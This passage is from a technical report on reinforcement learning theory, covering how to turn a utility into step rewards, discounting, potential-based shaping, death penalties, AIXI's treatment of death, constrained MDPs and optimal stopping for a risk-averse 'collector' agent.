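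The bigger drawback is the size of the rewards. With γ = 0.99, the divisor after 500 steps is 0.0066, so the same change in utility produces a reward about 150 times as large as at the start. With γ = 0.9, this takes only 48 steps. A learner that estimates values from experience has to fit numbers of very different sizes, and any error in measuring the utility grows by the same factor. The discount's mathematical advantages depend on bounded rewards, so they disappear too, and the agent is in effect solving the undiscounted problem in different units.

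### The shaping form

Another repair uses a formula from reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Badly chosen extra rewards can change what the agent should do. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for driving towards a goal but no punishment for driving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward again on each lap.

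Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Adding F lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s). The actions keep their order, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP.

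The formula tempts us to use the collector's utility as the potential and give no other reward. Each step then earns γuₜ₊₁ − uₜ, and over an episode of n steps the discounted rewards add up to

γⁿuₙ − u₀

This is a special case of an equation that Grześ (2017) derived in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In general, the shaped return is the original return plus γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where sₙ is the episode's final state.

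The result is a discounted final utility. If every episode has the same length n, γⁿ is a constant and the return matches the final utility exactly, up to scale and a constant. Suppose every episode lasts 51 steps and γ = 0.99. Collecting three items in the first step gives 0.599 × 1.386 = 0.830, and collecting five in the last step gives 0.599 × 1.792 = 1.073, so five items give the higher return, as they should. But if the agent can end the episode as soon as it has three items, they give 0.99 × 1.386 = 1.372, which is more than the five items give. The agent has a reason to finish early because it receives (γ − 1) × 1.386 = −0.014 in each step that it holds three items and does nothing.

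We could make all the collector's episodes the same length by setting a limit of, say, 100 steps and continuing each episode to that limit even after the collector has stopped or been destroyed. The state would have to keep N during the remaining steps because the rewards still depend on it.

The shaping formula and the plain increment differ by a simple amount:

u′ − u = (γu′ − u) + (1 − γ)u′

The last term rewards the agent for its utility level at every step. Without it, the sum of levels in the stopping-time identity disappears, leaving only the discounted final utility. In an endless episode with bounded utility, even that shrinks to zero, and every history has the return −u₀. Ng and colleagues wanted this, because shaping is supposed to leave the goal unchanged. But it also means that a shaping reward alone can't give an agent a goal in an endless episode.

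### Why shaping software may erase the utility

In ordinary shaping, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is a fault because it can make the agent prefer the wrong final state. In an example from Grześ with two final states, the first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

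Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. If a program cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps, the state at the cut counts as final for that run, even if other runs pass through it. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero isn't enough, because differences in potential between the states just before the end would still favour one ending over another.

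Setting the potential to zero in all final states is still the standard rule. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires it, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a designer must impose the condition explicitly if the agent learns the potential, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

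The standard rule sets the final potential to zero. For the collector, this would make every episode's return equal to −u₀, because the utility enters the return only through the final potential. Putting the utility into a shaping library that applies the rule correctly will therefore produce an agent that is indifferent between all policies.

Some designers break Grześ's rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials in final states to speed up learning. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, then under Grześ's rule all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however close the agent came. Non-zero final potentials can give these episodes different returns, but they may also change the optimal policy.

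### A discount close to 1

One could also keep the plain increments and move γ closer to 1. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) cites a 1962 result by David Blackwell that there is a critical discount factor for episodes of limited length. At or above it, every policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also optimal for the undiscounted sum.

An agent choosing between three items now and five items 50 steps later prefers the five only if γ exceeds (1.386/1.792)^(1/50), or about 0.9949. So γ = 0.995 is high enough, but γ = 0.99 is not. If the five items take 500 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.9995.

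A designer therefore has to know the environment to know which γ is safe. The result also covers only optimal policies, the weakest of the standards of match from earlier in the report. At γ = 0.995, the agent makes the right choice here but would still rank many other pairs of histories wrongly. Choosing γ this way suits a known environment with a solver that finds the exact optimum, but it doesn't reproduce the utility of every history, as we required for the collector.

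### Histories without end

So far, every exact repair has relied on the episode ending. Now suppose there is no hazard and the collector can gather forever. N and ln(1+N) then both grow without limit. An agent that gathers in every step and one that gathers in every second step both get infinite utility, so the utility can't rank them, even though the faster agent is always ahead, by an amount that approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

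Taking the logarithm of a discounted total, as in the previous section, avoids this. If the agent finds at most one item per step, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the faster agent has a utility of ln(1 + 100) = 4.615 and the slower one has a utility of ln(1 + 50.25) = 3.937.

Discounting the items inside the logarithm is a different goal from discounting the increments. Three items now still give 1.386, and five items after 50 steps give ln(1 + 5 × 0.605) = 1.393, so the agent barely prefers to wait for the five. With this utility, the learner should use γ = 1 for the increments, because the logarithm already includes the discount, and discounting again would count it twice. The increments still add up to a finite number, since later items change the utility less and less.

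Armstrong's *Utility versus reward function* treats endless histories more generally. Converting rewards to utilities is easy. By Theorem 3, if every reward lies between −l and l and γ is below 1, the discounted sum is a utility between −l/(1 − γ) and l/(1 − γ), and maximising discounted reward is equivalent to maximising this utility.

The other direction, from utility to discounted reward, requires a condition on the utility that Armstrong calls asymptotically ignoring the future. After any history of length m, the expected utilities of any two policies for continuing it must differ by less than f(m), a bound that shrinks to zero as m grows. Under this condition, the reward in his Theorem 4 is the change in expected utility under a reference policy, as in the previous section, divided by the discount weight. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also maximises the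 utility.

The rewards can grow without limit even if the utility is bounded. In Armstrong's example, the agent chooses between actions a and b forever, and choosing a in step i adds βⁱ to the utility, where β is between 0 and 1. With "always b" as the reference policy, the reward for choosing a in step m is (β/γ)ᵐ. If β = γ, this reward is always 1 and the utility is an ordinary discounted sum. If β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the reward is multiplied by 1.1 each step and reaches about 14,000 at step 100. Armstrong's post says the growth occurs when β is below γ, but by its formula the growth occurs when β is above γ.

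So the learner's γ should match the rate at which the utility itself discounts the future, but some utilities have no constant rate. For example, if choosing a in step i adds 1/i² to the utility, the utility is still bounded, but the reward for that choice has to be 1/i² divided by γⁱ, which grows without limit as i increases, for every γ below 1.

The goal of choosing a forever, Armstrong's counterexample from the previous section, fails the condition. After a million choices of a, the next choice can still change the utility from 1 to 0, so f(m) never falls below 1. The reference policy "always a" still gives suitable rewards, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the penalty for the first b also grows without limit once we divide by the discount weight. With γ = 0.99, it is about 152 after 500 steps.

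### Continuity and the existence of a best policy

When the history is endless, a best policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent can act or wait in each step, and acting for the first time in step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Acting in step 2 gives 0.5, and acting in step 100 gives 0.99. Acting one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets 0, so every policy is worse than some other policy.

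The utility in this example never exceeds 1, so a bounded utility isn't enough to guarantee a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility to be continuous, which means that events far enough ahead must matter arbitrarily little. More precisely, for any endless history, the highest and lowest utilities among all continuations of its first n steps must both approach the utility of the history itself as n grows. The utility in the example isn't continuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, because after any number of waits, some continuations have a utility close to 1 and others have a utility of 0.

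Wyeth and Hutter derive the existence of an optimal policy from continuity and from the compactness of the space of histories, which follows from having finitely many possible actions and observations in each step. One can see why this works as follows:

1. Because the utility is continuous on a compact space, there is one number εₙ for each n, shrinking to zero, such that nothing after step n can change the utility of any history by more than εₙ.
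2. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest attainable level.
3. There are only finitely many deterministic plans for the first step, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one of them. Among those, infinitely many also share a plan for the second step, and so on.
4. Put these shared plans together into one policy. For every n, it agrees for n steps with policies as close to the highest level as we like, so its own expected utility is at most εₙ below that level. Since εₙ shrinks to zero, the policy is optimal.

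In the 1 − 1/t example, the shared plan is to wait at every step. Policies that act later have utilities closer to 1, but the policy they converge to, always waiting, has a utility of 0.

A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous because late rewards can change it only slightly. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step 1,000 add at most 0.0043. The logarithm of one plus a discounted total is continuous for the same reason. Continuity also implies Armstrong's condition, because if all continuations have similar utilities, their average utilities under any two policies are similar too. Every continuous utility therefore has a reward of the kind Armstrong describes, and with γ = 1 the undivided increments also add up correctly, even over an infinite history.

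Adding a discount to the 1 − 1/t example produces a best policy. If the agent maximises γᵗ⁻¹ · (1 − 1/t) with γ = 0.99, it should act in step 10 or step 11, which tie at 0.822. With γ = 0.999, it should act in step 32. The answer depends on γ, and nothing in the original goal favours one value over another. When a goal has no best policy, the designer has to change the goal, and adding a discount does this implicitly.

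The collector example shows that a best policy can exist without continuity. The collector's utility has no upper limit, and after a million safe rounds it can still lose 5. It also fails Armstrong's condition, since stopping and gathering forever differ by nearly 5 in expected utility no matter how long the collector has survived. Its best policy is to gather until a round's expected reward turns negative.

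If episodes have a maximum length and there are finitely many actions and observations, then there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them must be best. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also assumes continuity to construct a continuous utility for each of a finite number of periods, where the distant future isn't a concern.

### Which discount fits which episode

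Plain increments with γ = 1 are the right choice for the collector. Other kinds of episode allow or require something else.

| Kind of episode | Reward for each step | Admissible discount |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with probability 1 under every policy | Plain increment | γ = 1 |
| The agent can postpone the end forever at no cost | Plain increment | γ = 1, with a deadline or a small cost for waiting |
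| May stop after any step with a fixed chance that the agent can't affect and the model leaves out | Plain increment | γ = 1 minus that chance |
| Always lasts the same number of steps | Plain increment, or the shaping form with the final potential kept | γ = 1 for the increment, any γ above 0 for the shaping form |
| Varies in length, and the algorithm needs γ below 1 | Increment divided by γᵗ, with a clock in the state | Any γ between 0 and 1, but late rewards become very large |
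| Limited length in one known environment, and only the best policy matters | Plain increment | Any γ above the critical value |
| Never ends, and the utility is continuous | Change in expected utility under a reference policy, divided by γᵗ if γ is below 1 | γ = 1, or a lower γ that keeps the divided rewards bounded |
| Never ends, and ln(1+N) grows without limit | None until the designer changes the utility | None |

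## Encoding death and a terminal penalty

The standard encoding makes death an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave and in which every reward is 0. It applies the penalty as a single reward of −P on the transition into that state. If the episode ends and γ = 1, the penalty lowers the total reward by exactly P, no matter when the agent dies.

The −5 and the 0 are both easy to get wrong. If a program gives a reward of −5 at every step in the destroyed state instead of only on entry, the total penalty for destruction is 500 at γ = 0.99 and infinite at γ = 1. The 0 matters because it determines how being dead compares with being alive.

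### What the zero means

Suppose a robot gets zero reward at every step, with γ = 0.99. It can live forever, or it can press a button that destroys it for a reward of −5. Living forever has a return of 0, so the robot should not press the button. If its designer adds a penalty of 0.1 for every step it survives, to make it hurry, living forever has a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. The button still gives −5, so the robot should now press it. Any penalty above 0.05 per step has this effect. If the designer instead adds a bonus of 0.1 per step, living forever has a return of 10, and destruction lowers the robot's return by 15 instead of 5.

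In an endless process, adding the same constant to every reward normally changes no decision, because every history's return changes by the same amount. This holds here if the designer also adds the constant in the death state. Subtracting 0.1 from each reward, both in life and in the death state, gives −10 for living and −15 for pressing the button, so the difference is again 5.

For the collector, the 0 follows from the increment reward. A step that changes neither N nor D does not change the utility, so its reward is 0 whether or not the collector is alive.

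### Missing probability as death

In some theories of universal agents, nobody chooses the reward for death. AIXI predicts its next percept (an observation and a reward) by weighing all the programs that might be producing its percepts. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure.

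Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step:

L = 1 − Σ P(e | history, action), summed over all percepts e

An agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy needs a history that ends in a percept. They then build a second environment with an explicit death state:

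1. Add a new percept, "dead", with a reward of 0.
2. Give it the missing probability L.
3. Once it has occurred, let it repeat forever.

Every policy has the same value in both environments because histories without the new percept keep their probabilities and rewards, and the new percept only adds terms with a reward of 0. Missing probability is therefore equivalent to the standard encoding with P = 0.

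The agent now seeks or avoids death depending on the sign of its other rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as another action has a value above 0. If its rewards are always negative, it takes an immediately fatal action whenever one exists. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 into the range −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. The same shift would not change the behavior of an agent whose probabilities add up to 1.

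An agent that avoids certain death may still accept some risk of dying. In the "perilous" environment of Wyeth and Hutter, the agent chooses action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If the chance of termination were 25%, always choosing action 2 would be worth 1.2, and the agent would choose it instead.

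When this agent dies, it loses only the rewards it would otherwise have earned. The reward is part of the percept, so a missing percept can't include a fixed penalty. To give an AIXI-like reward maximiser a penalty of 5 for being destroyed, a designer has to include an explicit percept for destruction.

Martin and colleagues also consider an agent that doesn't know how dangerous its environment is. Suppose a collector gives even odds to a 1% hazard and to no hazard. Each round it survives multiplies the odds of the hazard by 0.99. After 100 rounds it puts the probability of the hazard at 27%, and after 500 rounds at 0.7%, even if the hazard is real. The reasoning is correct, but the only possible evidence for the hazard is the agent's own death, which it can't learn from.

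They prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, given the actions it actually takes, falls to zero in the limit whatever the true risk. With a constant 1% hazard, though, only about 0.7% of agents survive 500 rounds, so few live long enough for their estimate to become that inaccurate. An agent that never goes near a cliff can also keep believing that a fall would kill it. A learner that trains over many episodes avoids the problem because it restarts each time it is destroyed and can count how often that happens.

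Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that a dangerously capable agent would destroy itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk. The idea also depends on the agent valuing death at 0, but an agent with an explicit death state can assign death a different value.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop making predictions while the world it was predicting carries on. The shortfall then measures the agent's ignorance, because another percept will come but the agent has no probabilities for it.

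They represent this ignorance by a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Roughly, it contains every way of sharing out the missing probability among the possible continuations. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility over the whole set. For a utility u that is never negative, the Choquet integral computes this number:

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 to infinity

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the agent can firmly assign to a utility of at least b. The missing probability after a history counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if every continuation of that history has utility at least b. In effect, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation wherever its predictions end.

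If the possible rewards are finite in number, never negative and include 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. That is the death state, so the two readings give every policy the same value. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest possible reward is 1. A history that breaks off then counts as earning 1 in every remaining step. The value V of always choosing action 2 satisfies

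V = ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · V) + ½ · 1

which gives V = 4/3. The pessimistic agent therefore chooses the risky action, because the worst future it considers possible is still fairly good.

| Possible rewards | Safe policy, both readings | Risky policy, death | Risky policy, ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 1 and 2, with 0 possible but never paid | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.333 | −1.667 |

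The last row subtracts 3 from the rewards in the first row. This reverses the agent's choice under the death reading but not under the ignorance reading, where both values fall by exactly 3. The pessimistic agent doesn't depend on the zero point, but it depends on which rewards its designer lists as possible, including rewards that never occur.

An agent that adopts either reading can act badly if the other is true. If the interaction ends, the pessimistic agent in the first row accepts a 50% risk of death in every step because it falsely believes it will keep earning at least 1. If the interaction continues, an agent with negative rewards and the death reading seeks an escape that doesn't exist. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and mention rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 as an alternative. The agent would then ignore the danger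 entirely and value the risky policy at 2.

The two readings also differ in how well a program can approximate the agent's values. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce better and better estimates that approach it from below, without showing how close they are. AIXI's probabilities are lower semicomputable. Under the ignorance reading, finding more probability for some continuation can only raise a policy's value, since the agent had already assumed the worst. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this value is lower semicomputable if the utility is lower semicomputable and never negative.

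Under the death reading, the value may not be lower semicomputable if rewards can be negative. When the agent raises its estimate of a bad continuation's probability, its value estimate falls, because it had counted that probability as death, which has value 0. Even where it holds, lower semicomputability is a weak property, because estimates that only rise aren't always enough to determine which of two actions is better.

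### How discounting shrinks the penalty

With γ below 1, the loss depends on when destruction comes. The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Steps until destruction | What a penalty of 5 counts for | Penalty that would count for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.52 | 5.53 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 13.7 |
| 200 | 0.670 | 37.3 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 761 |

Suppose someone offers an agent with no items one item now, but the item will destroy the agent 200 steps later. If the agent refuses, it gets nothing and survives. The item is worth 0.693 and the discounted penalty is 0.670, so the agent accepts. The true utility of accepting is 0.693 − 5 = −4.307.

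Discounting also makes the agent give up items to gain delays that don't increase its utility. If destruction is certain to come in 100 steps, postponing it to 200 steps raises the return by 1.83 − 0.67 = 1.16. The agent would give up its first item for this delay, although destruction lowers its utility by 5 either way.

### The limit for endless lives

For an agent that can live forever, no choice of bounded rewards repairs this. Suppose that every reward lies between −1 and 1. Compare an endless life with a history that is the same for k steps and then ends in destruction. The first k rewards are equal, and each later pair of rewards differs by at most 2. The returns therefore differ by at most

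2γᵏ + 2γᵏ⁺¹ + 2γᵏ⁺² + … = 2γᵏ/(1 − γ)

If the two histories contain the same items, their utilities differ by 5 for every k. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 × 0.99ᵏ, which falls from 5.002 at k = 367 to 4.95 at k = 368, so no such reward can represent the full penalty beyond step 367.

Doubling the reward range, or halving the scale on which rewards represent utility, extends the limit by only 69 steps. Adding memory to the state doesn't help, because the argument also applies to rewards that depend on the whole history.

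Bounded rewards can't even rank the histories correctly. If the utility is the penalty alone, U = −5D, then destruction after 10 steps and destruction after 10,000 steps have the same utility, so they must have the same return. But as destruction comes later, its return gets arbitrarily close to the return from an endless life. Destruction at any time must therefore have the same return as an endless life, which makes the agent indifferent between living forever and dying.

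With a fixed γ below 1, the only solution is to let the rewards grow without limit, which is impossible in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. The underlying problem is that the utility isn't continuous in the sense of the previous section, because an event arbitrarily far in the future can still change it by 5. The same problem affects Wyeth and Hutter's general agent. It can assign utilities directly to histories that end, but if it subtracts 5 from all of them regardless of length, Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists no longer applies.

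### Learning to avoid a bad state forever

A penalty that never fades also makes learning harder. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about endless sequences. An example is "never reach state q". The agent maximises the probability that the statement is true. This is the penalty without the items, since the utility is 1 for an endless life that avoids q and 0 for any other.

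They asked when a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy in an unknown environment. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that such an algorithm exists for a statement if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the statement is true. No fixed number is enough for "never reach q", because q could still be reached after any number of safe steps.

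A version of their example shows why. A robot must pull one of two levers at every step. Usually nothing happens. With probability p, one lever lets the robot out safely for good, and the other drops it into q. Always pulling the right lever succeeds with certainty, and always pulling the wrong one fails with certainty. Until the robot has seen one of these events, it can only guess which lever is which. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

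N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), the robot needs at least 161 samples if p = 0.01 and about 16,100 if p = 0.0001. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on an environment like this one, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed to succeed 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. The experiment illustrates the theorem but isn't part of its proof.

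Discounting makes a guarantee possible by ensuring that rare disasters have little effect on the expected return. With p = 0.0001, γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 5, always pulling the wrong lever has an expected discounted penalty of about 0.05, even though it is certain to destroy the robot eventually. An algorithm that only has to come within 0.1 of the best return therefore doesn't need to learn which lever is safe.

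Setting γ = 1 brings the difficulty back, even though the lever problem is sure to end. A time limit removes it, because "Don't reach q in the first 1,000 steps" is settled after 1,000 steps, and a danger too rare to show up in that time hardly affects the goal. Yang and colleagues also point to methods that assume a known minimum for the transition probabilities, and to methods that return the best error bound they can reach, which may be too wide to guarantee anything. The difficulty doesn't arise for a designer who already has the model, as we do for the collector.

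### Keeping the penalty at full size

The collector's episodes end, so setting γ = 1 is enough to keep its penalty at full size.

A transition-dependent discount adds little flexibility, because the recursion test fixes the discount at 1 on every step that the agent survives. Only the discount on the fatal transition can be chosen. Bowling and colleagues allow discounts of 0, and a discount of 0 on that transition cancels all later rewards. The penalty then counts only once, even if a program keeps giving a reward of −5 in the death state. However, this doesn't remove the effect of adding a constant to the reward on each step that the agent survives.

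Some designers will want late items to count for less while late destruction counts in full. A single discount can't do this, because it shrinks every later reward. The designer can instead keep γ = 1 and reduce the item rewards directly, for example by multiplying each one by 0.99ᵗ, but the state must then include the time step t.

If the algorithm requires a fixed γ below 1, the designer can divide the penalty by γᵗ, as with the increments in the previous section. The last column of the table above shows the results. The largest penalties are also the rarest. With a 1% hazard, a collector that always gathers is destroyed in exactly the 500th round about once in 15,000 episodes. A learner's estimates will therefore depend heavily on a few extreme events.

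### A cap on the probability of death

A designer might limit the probability of destruction instead of penalizing it, and tell the agent to collect as much as possible with at most a 10% chance of being destroyed. This kind of problem is called a constrained MDP.

Suppose the agent can do a safe job that yields three items, or a risky job that yields eight items but has a 20% chance of destroying the agent. Without the penalty, the utilities of the items are ln 4 = 1.386 and ln 9 = 2.197. The risky job exceeds the cap on risk. The best permitted plan is to choose between the jobs by tossing a fair coin, which gives a 10% risk of destruction and an expected utility of 1.792. The collector, which has a penalty of 5 for destruction, would choose the safe job, since the risky one is worth only 2.197 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.197. The cap leads to more risk here because it doesn't penalize risk below the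 limit.

The cap ranks the coin toss above the safe job and the safe job above the risky one, which no expected utility can do. The coin toss is an even mixture of the two jobs, so by independence it should rank below the safe job. The ranking also violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the coin toss and the risky job to be exactly as good as the safe job. The coin toss alone ranks above the safe job, but mixing in any further chance of the risky job breaks the cap and puts the mixture below the safe job.

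Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion about constrained MDPs using an environment with four possible histories. Their example for independence works, but their example for continuity is faulty because it assumes that a certain history violates the constraint, while the independence example requires the same history to satisfy it.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use a similar goal to argue against the reward hypothesis, one of the three dogmas in their title. They argue that gathering food within a survival budget violates independence and continuity, so no scalar reward can represent it. They are right about some budgets, including those that limit an average over many possible lives, as the 10% cap does.

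But a budget can also apply within each life. Suppose an animal has to keep its energy above zero, and its utility is ln(1 + food) if it does and −5 if it doesn't. Every history then has a utility, and an animal that maximises expected utility meets all four conditions. If the state includes the animal's food and energy and records whether its energy has ever run out, the increment rewards represent the goal exactly. Hamidi and Deacon's model of evolution also uses a criterion that applies to a single life, survival to reproductive age. The collector is averse to risk and satisfies the independence axiom, contrary to their claim that the axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals.

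*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains why a penalty for destruction cannot replace the cap, however well it is chosen. Let λ be the penalty. The risky job is then worth 2.197 − 0.2λ, which equals the value of the safe job when λ = 4.05. With a higher λ, only the safe job is optimal, and with a lower one, only the risky job is. At λ = 4.05, every mixture of the two jobs is optimal, including always taking the risky job, so no penalty makes the coin toss the only optimal choice.

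In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every starting state, but under a constraint, the best action in a state can depend on how likely the agent was to start somewhere else. In Szepesvári's example, an agent in the left state can stay and earn 0 on both of two rewards, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second, whose average must not fall below 0. An agent that starts in the right state earns 1 on both. With γ = 0, an agent that always starts on the left must always stay there. If it starts on the left only 75% of the time, it should move right from there with probability one third, because the second reward it earns when it starts on the right offsets the loss.

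Randomising can be hard to defend to the people affected, but Szepesvári shows that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard.

Algorithms for constrained problems usually adjust λ during learning, raising it when the agent breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári recommends changing λ quickly and the policy slowly. He reports that nearly all published methods with two speeds do the reverse, and that in his small simulation this made the policy swing endlessly between its extremes. He says he has not seen a complete analysis of the version he recommends. Zahavy and colleagues say their method of changing rewards covers constrained MDPs. That method averages over successive policies, so swings between the safe and the risky job can average out to the coin toss.

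A cap can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Before the coin toss, the agent's risk is 10%, which is within the cap. If the toss assigns it the risky job, the risk becomes 20%, and an agent that applies the cap again will refuse the job. To carry out the plan, the agent has to remember that it accepted the risk before the toss.

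## How an optimal agent behaves differently

With the collector's rewards settled and no discounting to shrink the penalty, we can now work out its best policy.

### When the collector stops

A round adds ln((N+2)/(N+1)) to the utility and brings an expected penalty of pP = 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The collector should gather as long as the gain exceeds the expected penalty. It therefore gathers a 19th item, which adds ln(20/19) = 0.0513, and then stops, because a 20th would add only ln(21/20) = 0.0488.

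This calculation covers only the next round, which is enough because the gain only falls. With fewer than 19 items, gathering once and then stopping is already better than stopping now. With 19 or more, every further round has a negative expected reward, so no series of further rounds is worth starting.

Looking one round ahead can fail when the gain rises. Suppose the items come in crates of eight, and a crate takes two rounds to open. The first round yields nothing and has an expected reward of −0.05, so an agent that looks one round ahead stops immediately, even though opening one crate would have an expected utility of 2.08.

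*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the theory of optimal stopping, gives the general condition. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule requires stopping, it also requires stopping in every later round, whatever happens. The one-step rule is always optimal in a monotone problem with a deadline, but not always in one without a deadline. For example, suppose that stopping after n rounds pays 1/(n+1) and never stopping pays 2. An agent following the rule takes 1 immediately, because waiting a round would reduce the payment to 1/2, but the best plan is never to stop.

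The collector has no deadline, but the chapter also proves that the rule remains optimal for payoffs like the collector's, which are a gain whose maximum over time has a finite expected value, minus a penalty that never decreases. The gain ln(1+N) meets its condition because the hazard limits how many items the collector can gather, and the penalty 5D never decreases because destruction is permanent.

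The collector survives all 19 rounds with probability 0.99¹⁹ = 0.826, so the best policy ends in destruction about one time in six, even though the penalty is large compared with the value of most items. Its expected utility is 1.987. Stopping a little too early or too late lowers this only slightly, to 1.968 at 15 items and 1.957 at 25.

The stopping point depends only on the product of the hazard p and the penalty P. If 1/(pP) is a whole number, the collector stops at 1/(pP) − 1 items.

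| Hazard p | Penalty P | Stops at | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 199 items | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 19 items | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3 items | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 items | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 items | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9 items | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1 item | 0.99 |

Making each round safer hardly changes the collector's chance of survival. If the hazard falls from 1% to 0.1%, the collector gathers about ten times as many items but is destroyed about as often. Its total risk depends mainly on P and is close to 1 − e^(−1/P) when the hazard is low enough for the collector to gather many items.

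### Additive agents with the same hazard

An agent that gets a reward of 1 per item, with the same penalty, never stops, because every round has an expected reward of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, however many items it has. It gathers 100 items on average before the hazard destroys it, for an expected utility of 95. The same behaviour has an expected utility of −0.91 under the collector's utility function.

An additive agent can have a reason to stop if the amount it would lose by being destroyed grows as it continues. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of a burglar who keeps everything he has stolen if he retires but loses all of it if he is caught. If he escapes each burglary with probability β and steals μ on average, he should retire once his total reaches βμ/(1 − β). With a 99% chance of escape and one item per burglary, he should retire once he has 99 items. *Applications. Markov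 Models*, another chapter on optimal stopping, reaches the same threshold by treating β as a discount factor on the final total.

A limited supply can also make an additive agent stop. Suppose an angler fishes in a lake with 20 fish, each remaining fish has a constant catch rate of 0.1 per hour, and each hour of fishing reduces utility by 0.05. An angler who values every fish at 1 should keep fishing while 0.1 times the number of fish left is more than 0.05, and so should catch all 20. If the angler's utility from fish is instead the logarithm of one plus the catch, then after N fish the next one is worth ln((N+2)/(N+1)), and the angler should leave after 13. But the additive angler would also leave after 13 if each hour reduced utility by 0.7, so stopping early is weak evidence of diminishing returns.

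### The same choice with a different past

Dependence on the past is a better sign. Suppose an agent with utility ln(1+N) faces no danger and has one choice left, between two items for certain and a fair coin flip for zero or five. The certain items give ln(N+3), and the coin gives half of ln(N+1) + ln(N+6). Doubling both and removing the logarithms leaves a comparison between

(N+3)² = N² + 6N + 9 and (N+1)(N+6) = N² + 7N + 6

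The first is larger by 3 − N, so the agent should take the certain items if it has fewer than three and the coin if it has more than three. It is indifferent at exactly three. The actions and their probabilities are the same in every case.

If the agent might arrive with either a small or a large total, its policy must depend on N to be optimal. Suppose it arrives with zero or six items, with equal probability. Always taking the certain items gives an expected utility of 1.648, and always taking the coin gives 1.556. Taking the certain items with zero and the coin with six gives 1.657, a small improvement that randomising between the two fixed choices can't achieve.

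An additive discounted problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal stationary policy, which takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state. Whenever the agent returns to a state, it faces the same actions, probabilities and future rewards, so an action that was best once is still best. Skalse and Abate use this fact to explain the intuition behind their theorem on transformed returns. A risk-averse agent, however, may need to know how much reward it already has to judge a gamble.

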